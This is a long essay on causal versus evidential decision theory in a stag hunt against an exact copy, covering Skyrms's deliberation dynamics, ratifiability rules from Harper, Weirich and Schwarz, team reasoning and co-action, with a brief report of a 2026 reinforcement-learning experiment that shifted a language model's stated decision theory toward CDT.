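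Skyrms later studied agents who treat each round of deliberation as an observation. The agent counts the act with the highest expected utility as having occurred once, then updates with a rule like Laplace's. If there are m acts and one of them has come out best in n of N rounds, its probability is (n + 1)/(N + m). In the worked game, credence in stag goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, which is a slower fall but also ends at hare.

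With even initial odds, both copies hunt hare, the risk-dominant act. The first calculation already favours hare, and later rounds make the hunter more certain of choosing it.

### What changes when the other player is a copy

Two ordinary players need a lot of shared knowledge to deliberate this way. Skyrms assumes that each knows the other's initial state of indecision and the rule the other uses, and that all this is common knowledge. Each can then go through the other's calculation and use the result as a forecast, which Skyrms calls updating by emulation. Exact copies can make this forecast with almost no further assumptions, because the hunter's own calculation is also the copy's as long as both start from the same p.

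Copying also removes a technical difficulty that Harper finds in the model. In his example, player 1 can comply or defy, and player 2 can punish or back down. If player 1 complies, player 1 gets 0.5 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 defies, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0.5 when player 2 backs down, and both get nothing when player 2 punishes. Starting from even odds, the Darwin rule gradually raises the probabilities of defying and of backing down. Harper asks whether player 1 could have reached these forecasts by Jeffrey's rule, which updates the probabilities of her own acts but keeps her credences about player 2, conditional on each act, fixed. He finds that matching two successive rounds would require one of these conditional credences to be about 1.2, which is impossible.

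The stag hunt with a copy has no such problem. Throughout her deliberation, the hunter's credence that the copy hunts stag stays at 1 conditional on her hunting stag and at 0 conditional on her hunting hare. If her credence that she will hunt stag falls from 0.50 to 0.40, Jeffrey's rule sets her credence that the copy will hunt stag to 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40. The model therefore fits a deterministic exact copy better than it fits the ordinary opponents Skyrms designed it for.

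The Darwin rule comes from evolutionary theory, so the result can also be read as describing a large population whose members meet at random and in which successful types become more common. Here p is the share of stag hunters. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms observes that such a population returns to everyone hunting hare whenever it is close to that state. Small random changes can eventually carry it to stag hunting and back, but if they are rare, it spends almost all its time hunting hare.

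But random meetings are a poor model of playing against a copy. Skyrms got more hopeful results in work with Robin Pemantle, where individuals learn whom to interact with. Stag hunters find one another, and if others then imitate whoever is doing best, hare hunters may gradually switch to stag. If every member of a population always met an exact copy of itself, stag hunters would get 4 and hare hunters 3 from the beginning, and stag would spread from any positive share. A causal deliberator's p does not move like this, because she values stag at 4p however sure she is that the copy will match her (an evidential deliberator would value it at 4). The drift towards hare comes from causal reasoning about the copy, and natural selection among pairs of copies would not produce it.

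### Whether the hunter must deliberate to the end

Armendt compares three ways of combining CDT with deliberation. His own, which he calls unadorned CDT, adds nothing to the theory. At each moment it endorses whichever act has the highest expected utility given the agent's current beliefs, and she may stop deliberating and act on that endorsement before her credences settle.

Joyce's version does require her to continue. He holds that an agent should not choose before she has used all the relevant information she can get for free, and each round of deliberation gives her some. Until she reaches equilibrium, her evidence is incomplete and her evaluation of the acts is provisional. Frank Arntzenius goes further and requires her to be in equilibrium all along, because he doubts that an ideally rational agent could have the wrong credences, even temporarily. On his view, the dynamical model merely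 helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

These differences matter most in unstable problems such as Death in Damascus. A man who stops deliberating after one round may have a reason to go to Aleppo, while one who continues ends up indifferent between the cities. Joyce would then have him pick one. Arntzenius would have him perform the corresponding mixed act, which Arntzenius takes to mean acting while his credences are divided in the right proportions. Armendt thinks all three can accept the practical shortcut of recognising the instability early and just picking.

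In the stag hunt, that shortcut would be a mistake for a hunter with a settled leaning. At p = 0.50 hare is better by 1, and its lead grows as she continues deliberating. Armendt's hunter may stop immediately and Joyce's must go on, but both hunt hare if they start at 0.50 and stag if they start at 0.80, so the disagreement affects only how certain the hunter is when she acts.

She therefore seems to gain nothing by continuing. Skyrms motivates deliberation with I. J. Good's theorem that an agent can expect to do at least as well by accepting free information before she chooses. But information is useful only if it might change her choice, and here it cannot. If another round has any downside, even a little lost time, she should act on the first calculation. Armendt observes that, in general, deliberation is rarely free, and Joyce would agree that sufficiently large downsides can justify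 stopping.

Arntzenius's version gives a different result, since neither 0.50 nor 0.80 is an equilibrium. A rational hunter must already have a p of 0, 3/4 or 1, and the equilibrium requirement does not determine which. Armendt reports that Arntzenius also counts foreseeable regret against an act, but this does not narrow the choice between the pure acts, because a hunter who is certain of stag expects to be glad she hunted stag, and likewise for hare. Arntzenius's version lacks the path to equilibrium that had selected one equilibrium over another, so his hunter has much the same freedom as on the permissive view.

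### Where the first credence comes from

Joyce's and Armendt's versions select an act, but only given a starting credence. In some games the starting credence hardly matters. In Harper's example of the threat, the Darwin rule leads player 1 to defy and player 2 to back down from any starting point that does not already make punishment certain. Most people would consider that the sensible outcome, because carrying out the threat would only hurt player 2. The starting credence matters more in the stag hunt, where three quarters of the possible starting points lead to hare and the rest to stag.

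Harper argues that the model can give bad advice if one takes the starting point as given. In another of his examples, from David Kreps and Robert Wilson, player 1 can take a safe 0.6, or she can choose Left or Right and leave player 2 to guess which. When player 2 guesses Left, player 1 gets 1 if she chose Left and 0.8 if she chose Right. When player 2 guesses Right, she gets 0 if she chose Left and 0.2 if she chose Right. Player 2 gets 0.6 for a correct guess and 0.4 for a wrong one.

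If player 1 starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of her three acts and player 2 starts with even odds, Left and Right are each worth 0.5 to player 1. The safe act is worth 0.6, so she moves towards it. As she does, she keeps Left and Right equally likely, which gives player 2 no reason to move away from even odds. Player 1 therefore ends up certain to choose the safe act.

Harper thinks player 1 should choose Left. Right cannot be part of a rational solution, because player 2 would work out that she had chosen it and guess correctly, leaving her with 0.2 when she could have had 0.6. So if player 2 ever gets to move, he should infer that she chose Left, and she will get 1. Player 1 can discover this by thinking about the game, but the Darwin rule never leads her to this solution from the symmetrical start. Harper concludes that the model needs some restriction on which initial probabilities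 are reasonable, and that finding one would bring it closer to classical game theory, where players derive their probabilities from reasoning about the game.

The criticism applies to the stag hunt, but Harper's remedy doesn't help there, because stag and hare both pass his test, a version of ratifiability in which the other player works out what the agent will do and makes the best reply. Skyrms's results about inductive deliberation don't rule out either act. They show that agents who begin with some credence in every act can end up only at Nash equilibria, and only with acts that are not weakly dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. Stag and hare both meet these conditions.

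A credence of 1/2, which a theorist might still defend as natural for someone with no evidence either way, is hard to maintain against a partner the agent knows to be rational. It also depends on how she counts her options. Suppose there are four equally good trails for hunting the stag, and two stag hunters succeed whichever trails they use. If she divides her credence equally among the four trails and the hare, she starts with 0.80 on stag, and deliberation makes her certain that she will hunt it. The extra trails don't change what she or the copy can gain, but they reverse the outcome of her deliberation.

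A hunter who knows her own rule has a further reason not to start at 1/2. She can work out that her credence in stag will be 0.40 after the next round and close to zero after five. If she is sure of this, it is odd for her to keep a credence of 0.50 in the meantime, just as it would be odd to be unsure whether it will rain while being certain that the next forecast will rightly convince you it won't. Skyrms replies to worries of this kind that computation gives the agent new information, since she does not know the result of a sum until she has done it. That is a fair defence of a hunter who has not yet done the arithmetic, but in the worked game she can do it in a minute. After that, only the equilibrium credences are defensible, and they include both certainty of stag and certainty of hare.

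Another response is to let her change p by making up her mind. At p = 0.50 she could resolve to hunt stag, and if the resolution were firm, CDT would then endorse carrying it out. The rules that seek the good forbid this step because, at her present credence, stag is worth 2 and the status quo is worth 2.5. The prohibition makes sense with an ordinary partner, since it is wishful thinking to become confident that he will hunt stag because it would be nice if he did. But with an exact copy, the confident belief would be true if she formed it, and she would then have good evidence for it. A defender of the dynamics needs to explain why beliefs about one's own choice may respond only to expected utilities calculated before the change. Armendt acknowledges that other influences on those beliefs are possible but leaves them for another occasion.

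### Whether she can have credences about her own choice

Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, reject this approach because they deny that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. They argue that to treat an act as a real option, she must regard it as up to her, which she can't do while also predicting it. Joyce and others reply that people often have well-founded expectations about their own choices while still making them.

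One argument for the denial is that a bet on one's own act can change the choice it was supposed to help predict. We commonly measure someone's credence by the odds she would accept, but a bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it. A hunter with p = 0.60, for example, would ordinarily hunt hare. With a ticket that pays 1 unit of utility if she hunts stag, stag is worth 4 × 0.60 + 1 = 3.4, so she hunts stag instead.

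The copy offers a partial way around this. Suppose the hunter has a ticket that pays 1 if the copy hunts stag, and the copy has a matching ticket on her. By causal standards, the ticket adds p to the value of each act, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. The price she would pay for it shows how confident she is that the copy will hunt stag and, since she knows that their acts will match, how confident she is that she will too.

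Someone who agrees with Spohn and Levi can turn this argument around. If she cannot have a credence about her own act while deliberating, and she knows that the copy will do what she does, then she cannot have a credence about the copy's act either. This would matter little for CDT in the prisoner's dilemma, where confessing dominates. In the stag hunt, however, p would have no value in the formula U(stag) = 4p, so CDT would give no verdict. If a causal theorist treats conditional credences as basic, she could still ask what the copy does on the supposition that she hunts stag, and on the supposition that she hunts hare. These credences are enough to show that both acts are ratifiable, but not to start the deliberation that was meant to choose between them.

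We can keep Skyrms's model by reading p more weakly, as a measure of how strongly the hunter is inclined towards stag. But the inclination can affect the value of stag only if it bears on what the copy will do, and then it serves as the credence that Spohn and Levi reject. Armendt requires less of an agent than Joyce does. On his view, she need not keep forming new beliefs about her choice as she deliberates, but she must use any relevant ones she has.

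In 2026, researchers tested how training against copies affects a language model's views on decision theory. They trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning on 32 prompts, each a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. If both cooperated, each got 1, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2, or 10 in some versions, and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 responses to a prompt at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average, which favoured defection. After 70 training steps, the model named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before, measured over 1,000 samples. On 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the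 other way. Three of those 24 answers concerned a stag hunt, although none of the training games was one. The researchers did not report how the model played the stag hunt before and after training. With the worked game's payoffs, their scoring method would favour stag only if more than three quarters of the other responses in the group chose it.

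## Choosing the better of two ratifiable acts

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, a hunter ends up choosing whichever act her initial credence favours. But before she starts deliberating, she can work out that she will expect 4 if she decides on stag and 3 if she decides on hare. Either expectation would be correct, because her partner is an exact copy. Some causal theorists think she should use this knowledge. They keep a causal test that an act must pass and add a rule for ranking the acts that pass it. Whether the rule selects stag depends on which expected utilities it compares.

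### Three rules applied to the worked game

Harper says the agent should choose the ratifiable act with the highest unconditional causal utility. That utility can change while she deliberates, so Weirich takes the rule to refer to its value at the last moment for deliberation. Since stag and hare are both ratifiable, the rule gives the same verdict as CDT alone, and that verdict still depends on her value of p at that moment.

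Weirich's own rule, from 1986, starts with a more lenient causal test. An act fails if, supposing the agent chooses it, some alternative would do better, unless a series of further switches, each at least as good as staying put, would lead her back to the original act. The rule then ranks the acts that pass by how well she does if she chooses them, taking into account what else would be true, including the copy's choice. Stag and hare both pass because both are ratifiable. Stag has a value of 4 and hare a value of 3, so she should hunt stag.

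The exception for switching back handles problems like Death in Damascus, where choosing either city gives the man a reason to prefer the other. Since switching only leads him back, Weirich does not count that reason against either city. The exception also guarantees that at least one act passes if the number of acts is finite. We can start with any act and move to an alternative whenever one rules out the current act. No series of switches leads back from the new act, so none of the earlier acts can rule it out. The search must therefore end at an act that passes.

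Schwarz's 2014 post *Back to ratificationism?* considers a simpler rule: among the ratifiable acts, choose one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's choosing it. Since U_stag(stag) = 4 and U_hare(hare) = 3, the rule selects stag whatever the value of p. If the hunters have independent spinners, the rule still selects stag, because the ratifiable mixture at 3/4 is worth only 3.

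Schwarz calls this a "look-and-leap" alternative to Skyrms's gradual model. A hunter who starts at p = 0.50 compares the points where deliberation could end and goes straight to the best one. Schwarz observes that agents who do this generally get better results than agents who move step by step. But he notes that evidence drives the changes of belief in Skyrms's model, while the leap seems to require some other kind of change.

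### Whether last-moment utilities are out of date

Weirich argues against Harper's rule using the Nice Demon. In this problem, each of two acts pays only if the demon has predicted it, and one pays 1 while the other pays 2. Suppose that just before choosing, the agent is very confident that the demon has predicted the act that pays 1. Both acts are ratifiable, and that act has the higher expected utility, so Harper's rule selects it. Weirich thinks this is the wrong choice, since the agent could have been certain of getting 2. He argues that the utilities calculated just before the choice are out of date once she reaches a decision, because they omit the information the decision provides.

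The worked game has the same feature. At p = 0.50, Harper's rule gives stag a value of 2, the average of 4 and 0. But once a hunter decides on stag, she knows the copy will hunt stag too, so she never acts on an expected payoff of 2.

Weirich describes an ideal agent who thinks instantaneously and already knows everything she could discover by reasoning alone. He allows that Harper's recommendation may be plausible when thought takes time, since the agent may then have to decide using evidence from slightly earlier.

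Even for an ideal agent, the argument doesn't establish Weirich's own ranking. It gives her a reason to stop using the 2, but not to compare 4 with 3. Deciding on stag would give her information that makes stag better by 1, and deciding on hare would give her information that makes hare better by 3. Both comparisons are up to date, but Weirich's and Schwarz's rules instead take one number from each.

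This is easy to miss in the worked game because hare yields 3 whatever the copy does. It is clearer in Robert Aumann's version of the stag hunt, which *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman 2018) discusses. Two stag hunters get 9 each, and two hare hunters get 7 each. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8. An agent who has decided on stag against her exact copy compares 9 with 8, while one who has decided on hare compares 7 with 0. Under either of the two rules, she would compare 9 with 7, although no agent ever has a choice between those payoffs.

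### The Shell Game

Harper's and Schwarz's rules discard unratifiable acts before they rank the others. Skyrms's Shell Game shows why this can be a mistake. An agent gets 10 cents for choosing shell 1, $10 for shell 2 and $20 for shell 3, but shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act. A rule that first discards unratifiable acts therefore recommends a sure 10 cents over a sure $20.

Weirich considers shell 3 the rational choice. All three shells pass his more lenient test, since an agent who switches from shell 2 to shell 3 would then have a reason to switch back. Shell 3 then ranks first by what the agent gets if she chooses it.

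| Rule | Worked game | Shell Game with pure acts only |
|---|---|---|
| Harper | Stag if p is above 3/4, hare if it is below | Shell 1 |
| Weirich (1986) | Stag | Shell 3 |
| Schwarz's proposal in *Back to ratificationism?* | Stag | Shell 1 |

Harper replies that the agent should use a mixture. Suppose the agent chooses shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and the predictor arranges the money for each choice with the same probabilities. Since the predictor leaves $100 under shell 3 if she foresaw shell 2, and $200 under shell 2 if she foresaw shell 3, each of these shells is then worth about $73 to the agent, and shell 1 is worth nothing. The mixture is ratifiable and far better than 10 cents. Weirich's set-up excludes this solution by making the world deterministic or heavily penalising randomisation, and he thinks a decision theory should still give sensible advice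 in such cases.

Schwarz suggests in *Back to ratificationism?* that being undecided can be one of the agent's options. In his variant, the agent can open a black box, open a white box, or take 1 cent and open neither. If the predictor predicted black, the white box holds $1,000,000 and the black box $2. If the predictor predicted white, the black box holds $1,000 and the white box $1. If the predictor predicted neither, both boxes are empty. Taking the cent is the only ratifiable pure act. But a state of indecision in which the agent is about 99.9 per cent inclined towards the white box is also ratifiable, and its expected payoff is about $999.

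Schwarz was not fully convinced by this solution, since an agent might face a severe penalty for remaining undecided. Schwarz's later *Decision problems without equilibria* describes a traveller who can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has probably foreseen the traveller's choice, even if it results from indecision. If he foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he waits in that city, and going there has a value of −1, compared with 0 for the other of the two and −10 for Homs. If he foresaw Homs, going there has a value of −20, and going to either of the other cities has a value of −25. Only Homs is ratifiable, and in every stable state of indecision the traveller is at least 60 per cent inclined to go there. Schwarz can't decide whether to accept this or relax the ratifiability requirement.

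Hunting stag is ratifiable, so the Shell Game is not a direct objection to it, but the game does make a strict ratifiability test harder to justify. A theorist who dropped the test and ranked every act by its value if chosen would have to recommend taking only one of Newcomb's boxes. Weirich's lenient test avoids this because, on the supposition that the agent takes one box, taking both is better by £1,000, and no series of improvements leads back to taking one. But Weirich reports that Ellery Eells's reaction to a problem similar to the Shell Game was the opposite of his own.

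### Whether the ranking brings evidential reasoning back

As Skyrms observed, U_X(X) equals V(X). In the worked game, both acts pass the causal test, so an evidential comparison makes the choice.

The theories still agree here when the copy is less reliable. Suppose the partner matches the agent with probability m, whatever she does, and m is at least 1/2. Stag is ratifiable when 4m is at least 3, and EDT prefers it when 4m is greater than 3, so the causal test never changes the verdict, apart from a tie at m = 3/4. The test also makes no difference in the three problems Weirich uses to motivate his rule, Death in Damascus, the Nice Demon and the Shell Game. Every act passes in all three, so the second step determines the choice.

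Weirich's rule nevertheless disagrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Someone who takes one box gives up £1,000 she could have had. Hunting stag involves no such loss, because the copy is hunting stag too and she would get 1 less by hunting hare. The usual causal objection to EDT therefore does not apply to hunting stag, though it may apply to her reason for ranking stag above hare, which is that hunting stag indicates something good about a copy she can't influence.

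Weirich gives a different reason for the ranking. Suppose a hunter is already disposed to hunt hare. Stag is a bad choice given that disposition, but the disposition is good only if hare is the right choice. If she holds the disposition fixed, she can't compare the acts independently of it. Weirich would therefore have her consider how things would have developed on each choice from what he calls the independence point, before the disposition existed. He associates this backtracking with EDT, but says its purpose is to make the comparison independent, not to favor an act for being good evidence.

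This motive works well for the predictors in Weirich's examples. He assumes that the agent's disposition causes her choice and that the predictor bases the prediction on the same disposition, so a different disposition would have led to a different prediction. But an exact copy has its own disposition, and hers does not cause it. To give stag a value of 4, she has to suppose that both hunters developed differently from a point before either had a disposition.

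This is reasonable if the hunters share an origin, for example because someone installed the same program in both. But the worked game as described also allows the hunters to be exact copies by coincidence. In that case, supposing that one had developed a different disposition gives no causal reason to suppose the same of the other. The 4 then depends on the agent's certainty that they match, which is the evidential consideration Weirich wanted to avoid. He says a full theory of independence is beyond the scope of his paper, so his rule does not settle this case.

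A strict causal theorist can also reject the goal behind the ranking. Weirich thinks a decision should aim first at the best consequences and then at the best life as a whole, including parts before the choice. Someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to adopt the second aim. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, acknowledges that his proposal goes outside pure causal decision theory. The independence motive helps explain why his rule is not simply EDT, but a causal theorist can reject the rule without being inconsistent.

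In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow argues that agents should ignore news about how good the world already is and prefer the act that gives better news about how much it improves things. In the worked game, a hunter who decides on stag learns that she is getting 1 more than she would by hunting hare, while one who decides on hare learns that she is getting 3 more than she would by hunting stag. Gallow's view therefore favours hare whatever the value of p. These are the same differences that make hare risk-dominant. So a causal theorist can agree that Harper's utilities are out of date and still recommend hare.

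In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) objects to theories of graded ratifiability because they conflict with the platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. Any rule that forbids hare also conflicts with this platitude. A hunter who has decided on hare knows that the copy will hunt hare, so she knows that hare is her best option. Weirich could reply that she knows this only because she made a bad decision, but he would need to show that the decision was bad without relying on his rule.

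### Using intentions to coordinate

Some theorists try to derive the better outcome from how rational players reason, rather than from a rule for ranking acts. They often start with a simpler game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low, getting 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Gold and Colman report that almost everyone in experiments chooses High. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why, because each player has a reason to choose High only if she expects the other to, and the other is in the same position.

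In *Initiating Coordination* (2007), Weirich argues that ideal individual players can solve the problem by forming intentions. He contrasts them with what Howard Sobel calls "hyperrational" players, who raise the probability of an act only if it already maximises utility. Neither hyperrational player can make the first move towards High. A fully rational player can intend High because of what the intention would achieve. If her partner foresees her intention, perhaps from an announcement or from knowing her character, he maximises his utility by choosing High. She then has good reason to carry it out.

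Weirich requires this last step because an intention needs both good effects of its own and reasons to perform the intended act. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, intending to drink a toxin would have good effects, but the agent has no good reason to drink it. Weirich compares the intention to choose High with a contestant's belief that she will win, which she adopts because it gives her confidence. If that confidence makes her play well enough to win, the belief becomes justified.

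With an ordinary partner, the argument is less effective in the stag hunt than in Hi-Lo. Weirich says that an increase in the probability of High is enough to start coordination. In Hi-Lo, High is the better choice for anyone more than 1/3 confident that the partner will choose it. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose confidence in her partner rises from 50 to 60 per cent should still hunt hare, because hare is worth 3 and stag has an expected value of only 2.4. To hunt stag, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that her partner intends to hunt stag and will act on that intention.

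An announcement may not give her that assurance. Gold and Colman describe Aumann's argument that in his version of the game, each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to hunt herself, so announcing "stag" reveals nothing about her plans. The argument is weaker in the worked game, where a hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever her partner does and so gains nothing by misleading him.

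An exact copy removes this uncertainty, because a hunter who firmly intends to hunt stag knows that the copy intends it too. But Weirich says that forming the intention is rational because it triggers coordination, and the hunter's intention can't trigger anything in a causally isolated copy. If she evaluates the intention by its causal consequences, its value is 4 times her credence that the copy will form the same intention, which brings back the 3/4 threshold. Once she intends to hunt stag, she has a reason to keep that intention, but the same is true of an intention to hunt hare. Weirich's argument applies to the copy only if the hunter is allowed to form her intention because it correlates with the copy's.

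### Team reasoning

In the theory of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions, a player asks "What should we do?" She finds the combination of acts that is best for the group and then does her part in it. Gold and Colman apply the theory to both Hi-Lo and the stag hunt. If the players know that both of them reason this way, each chooses High in the first game and stag in the second. A team reasoner can identify the best combination without first predicting her partner's act.

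Team reasoning differs from caring about the other player's payoff. Gold and Colman consider players who value a weighted average of their own payoff and their partner's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so the weights make no difference and the players still have to choose between two equilibria. In the worked game, if both players weight the two payoffs equally, each values an outcome where one hunts stag and the other hunts hare at 1.5. The threshold for hunting stag falls from 3/4 to 3/8, so a hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare would hunt stag. But if she expected her partner to hunt hare, she would still prefer hare, by 3 to 1.5.

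Weirich points out that a different change in preferences could solve Hi-Lo. A player who cared enough about doing her part for the team would prefer High whatever her partner did. The value she placed on doing her part would have to exceed 1 in Hi-Lo and 3 in the worked game, where hunting stag alone means giving up a certain hare. But with such preferences, she would no longer be playing the worked game.

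Hare's safety also matters when a team reasoner is unsure whether her partner reasons the same way. Bacharach's theory includes a probability ω that a player will think of the pair as "we". Suppose the team's payoff is the sum of the two individual payoffs, and a partner who thinks as an individual will hunt hare. If the team reasoner hunts stag, the pair's expected payoff is 8ω + 3(1 − ω), while hunting hare gives it 6. She should therefore hunt stag if ω is above 3/5. At ω = 0.70, this means accepting an expected payoff of 2.8 for herself, instead of the 3 she would get from hare, for the sake of the pair. Sugden's theory does not require this of her, because she engages in team reasoning only if she has assurance that her partner will too.

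Playing against an exact copy provides that assurance. If she thinks as a member of the pair, so does the copy, and they get 4 each. Both hunting stag is also the outcome each copy prefers for herself, which answers one of Weirich's objections to team reasoning, that it permits people to act against their own preferences. Team reasoning therefore carries over from Hi-Lo to the stag hunt with a copy, provided that the hunters think of themselves as a team.

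Both copies might instead think as individuals, and Gold and Colman doubt that instrumental rationality could rule this out. Bacharach regards identifying with a group as a psychological process, while Sugden regards it as a choice that instrumental reasoning can't assess. Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should say whether to act as an individual or as part of a group. Gold and Colman reply that instrumental reasoning can compare these options only by someone's goals, so we must already have settled whether those goals are the individual's or the group's. They think that a requirement to identify with the group would need some other basis, such as morality. A causal theorist would need a different argument to show that stag is the only rational choice for a hunter who cares only about her own payoff.

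## The evidential argument for stag

An evidential theorist has an argument that stag is the only rational choice, even for a hunter who cares only about her own payoff. The argument needs no rule for ranking ratifiable acts and no assumption that the hunters think as a team. A hunter could put it to herself like this:

1. The copy will do whatever I do.
2. So r, the probability that the copy hunts stag given that I do, is 1. The probability that it hunts hare given that I do is also 1.
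3. I should value each act by its expected payoff given that I perform it.
4. Stag is worth 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4 and hare is worth 3, so I should hunt stag.

A causal theorist can accept every part of this argument except the way it values acts, because the copying is part of the game and both probabilities follow from it.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) traces the same disagreement in Newcomb's problem to two kinds of conditional. Evidential theorists rely on indicatives, such as "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire." Causal theorists, including Lewis, rely on counterfactuals, such as "If I took only one box, I would be a thousand poorer than I will be after taking both." A hunter who is about to hunt hare can truly say, "If I hunt stag, we will both get 4." On the usual causal reading, it is also true that if she hunted stag, she would get nothing, because the copy is about to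 hunt hare. She acts on the first conditional if she follows EDT and on the second if she follows CDT.

### What the calculation leaves out

The argument doesn't use the hunter's credence p. Suppose p is 0.05, so she is nearly certain that both hunters will end up with hares. U(stag) is then only 0.2, but V(stag) is still 4, because it depends only on what happens if she hunts stag, however unlikely she thinks that is. As long as she has some credence in each act, she can ignore her forecast of her own choice. EDT therefore avoids the problem of decision dependence that CDT has in this game.

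Risk dominance is also irrelevant to the evidential argument. Suppose hare pays 3.9 instead of 3. The causal threshold rises from 3/4 to 3.9/4, or 0.975, so a causal hunter who is 97 per cent sure that the copy will hunt stag should now hunt hare. Hare also risk-dominates stag, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 15.21 when both hunt hare and only 0.01 when both hunt stag. An evidential hunter should still hunt stag, because she expects 4 from stag and 3.9 from hare.

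Making the lone stag hunt more dangerous does not change EDT's verdict either. Suppose hare is again worth 3 but hunting stag alone yields −1,000,000. CDT then recommends stag only if p is above about 99.9999 per cent, but V(stag) remains 4 because the probability of that loss, conditional on the hunter's choosing stag, is zero. Ignoring such a loss would be reckless with an ordinary partner, so the evidential argument relies heavily on the hunter's certainty that the copy is exact.

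### The same result from symmetry

Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, conclude that stag is the rational choice without mentioning evidential decision theory. They think the Nash equilibrium rests on two conflicting assumptions: that each player knows the other is equally rational and faces the same situation, and that she tests an equilibrium by supposing that only she changes her strategy. In their alternative, the co-action equilibrium, each player assumes that the other will independently adopt the same strategy as she does, and chooses the best strategy on that assumption.

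Let x be the probability with which both hunters hunt stag, using separate spinners. In the worked game, each hunter's expected payoff is

W(x) = 4x² − 3x + 3.

The curve of W bends upwards throughout, so its highest point must be at one end. W is 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, so both players should hunt stag for certain. Sasidevan and Sinha reach the same conclusion, but their claim that W rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1 in a stag hunt is false for these payoffs. W first falls from 3 to about 2.44 at x = 3/8, and gets back to 3 only at x = 3/4.

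The formula matches the one for the status quo in Skyrms's model of deliberation, with x in place of p. Skyrms's hunter holds her credence about the copy fixed when she compares stag and hare, so she moves from even odds towards hare. If she instead changed both hunters' probabilities together in whichever direction raised W, she would move from even odds towards stag.

Under co-action, as under EDT, a player judges each option by supposing that the partner takes it too. For a deterministic copy, only x = 0 and x = 1 are possible, so the co-action calculation reduces to the evidential comparison of 3 with 4. But Sasidevan and Sinha derive the matching from shared rationality and a symmetrical game. This is a weaker basis than exact copying, because rational hunters with different expectations can choose differently. A defender of Nash can also deny the alleged conflict, because we can ask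 whether one player could gain by changing her strategy alone without predicting that equally rational players will differ.

Anatol Rapoport and Douglas Hofstadter had earlier used symmetry to argue for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Ken Binmore objected that they considered only the outcomes in which the players do the same thing, which in effect turns two individual decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha avoid this restriction by letting players with the same strategy perform different acts, so they sometimes recommend a mixed strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 10 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, each player should cooperate with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of about 3.67.

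A deterministic exact copy rules out that mixture, because the players can get the 10 only if their acts differ. Binmore's objection is also weaker against the evidential hunter. She considers only matching outcomes because she knows no others can occur, and she compares them by her own payoff.

### Why this dispute differs from the one about the prisoner's dilemma

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagines two prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. Lewis would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of making the same choice. He reasons that his choice would not affect whether he got the million, so taking the $1,000 would leave him $1,000 richer either way.

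A hunter who hunts stag with her copy passes up nothing, unlike Lewis's prisoner, who forgoes money he could have taken if he leaves the thousand. Stag is ratifiable, so a causal theorist can approve of her choice while rejecting her reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel draws this distinction in a related debate, arguing that even where EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons.

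A small change to the game shows that causal and evidential theorists have different reasons for hunting stag. Suppose hunting hare yields 4.1 if the partner hunts stag and still yields 3 if the partner hunts hare. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, since hare is better by 0.1 if the copy hunts stag and by 3 if it hunts hare. A causal theorist who had approved of stag must now reject it, while an evidential theorist still compares 4 with 3 and hunts stag.

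Even in the original game, the two sides partly disagree. EDT always forbids hare, while many causal theorists permit it or, when p is low, require it.

### Whether the evidential hunter merely seeks good news

Causal theorists often object that EDT recommends acts because they are signs of a good outcome, even when the acts do nothing to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious". This objection is harder to apply to hunting stag.

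V(stag) exceeds V(hare) by 1. We can divide this advantage into the value of the news about the copy and the effect of the hunter's own act, but the division depends on which we count first. Suppose she plans to hunt hare and expects the copy to do the same. If we count the news first, learning that the copy will hunt stag is worth nothing to her, because hare yields 3 either way. She then gains 1 by switching to stag, so the whole advantage comes from her act. If we count the act first, she loses 3 by switching to stag while the copy still hunts hare, and the news that the copy will hunt stag is then worth 4.

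The table makes the same division for the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, using the earlier prison terms and counting each year as −1.

| Comparison | Partner's act when measuring the effect | Value of the news | Effect of the agent's act | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag over hare | Copy hunts stag | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Stag over hare | Copy hunts hare | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| Silence over confessing | Twin stays silent | +5 | −1 | 4 |
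| Silence over confessing | Twin confesses | +7 | −3 | 4 |

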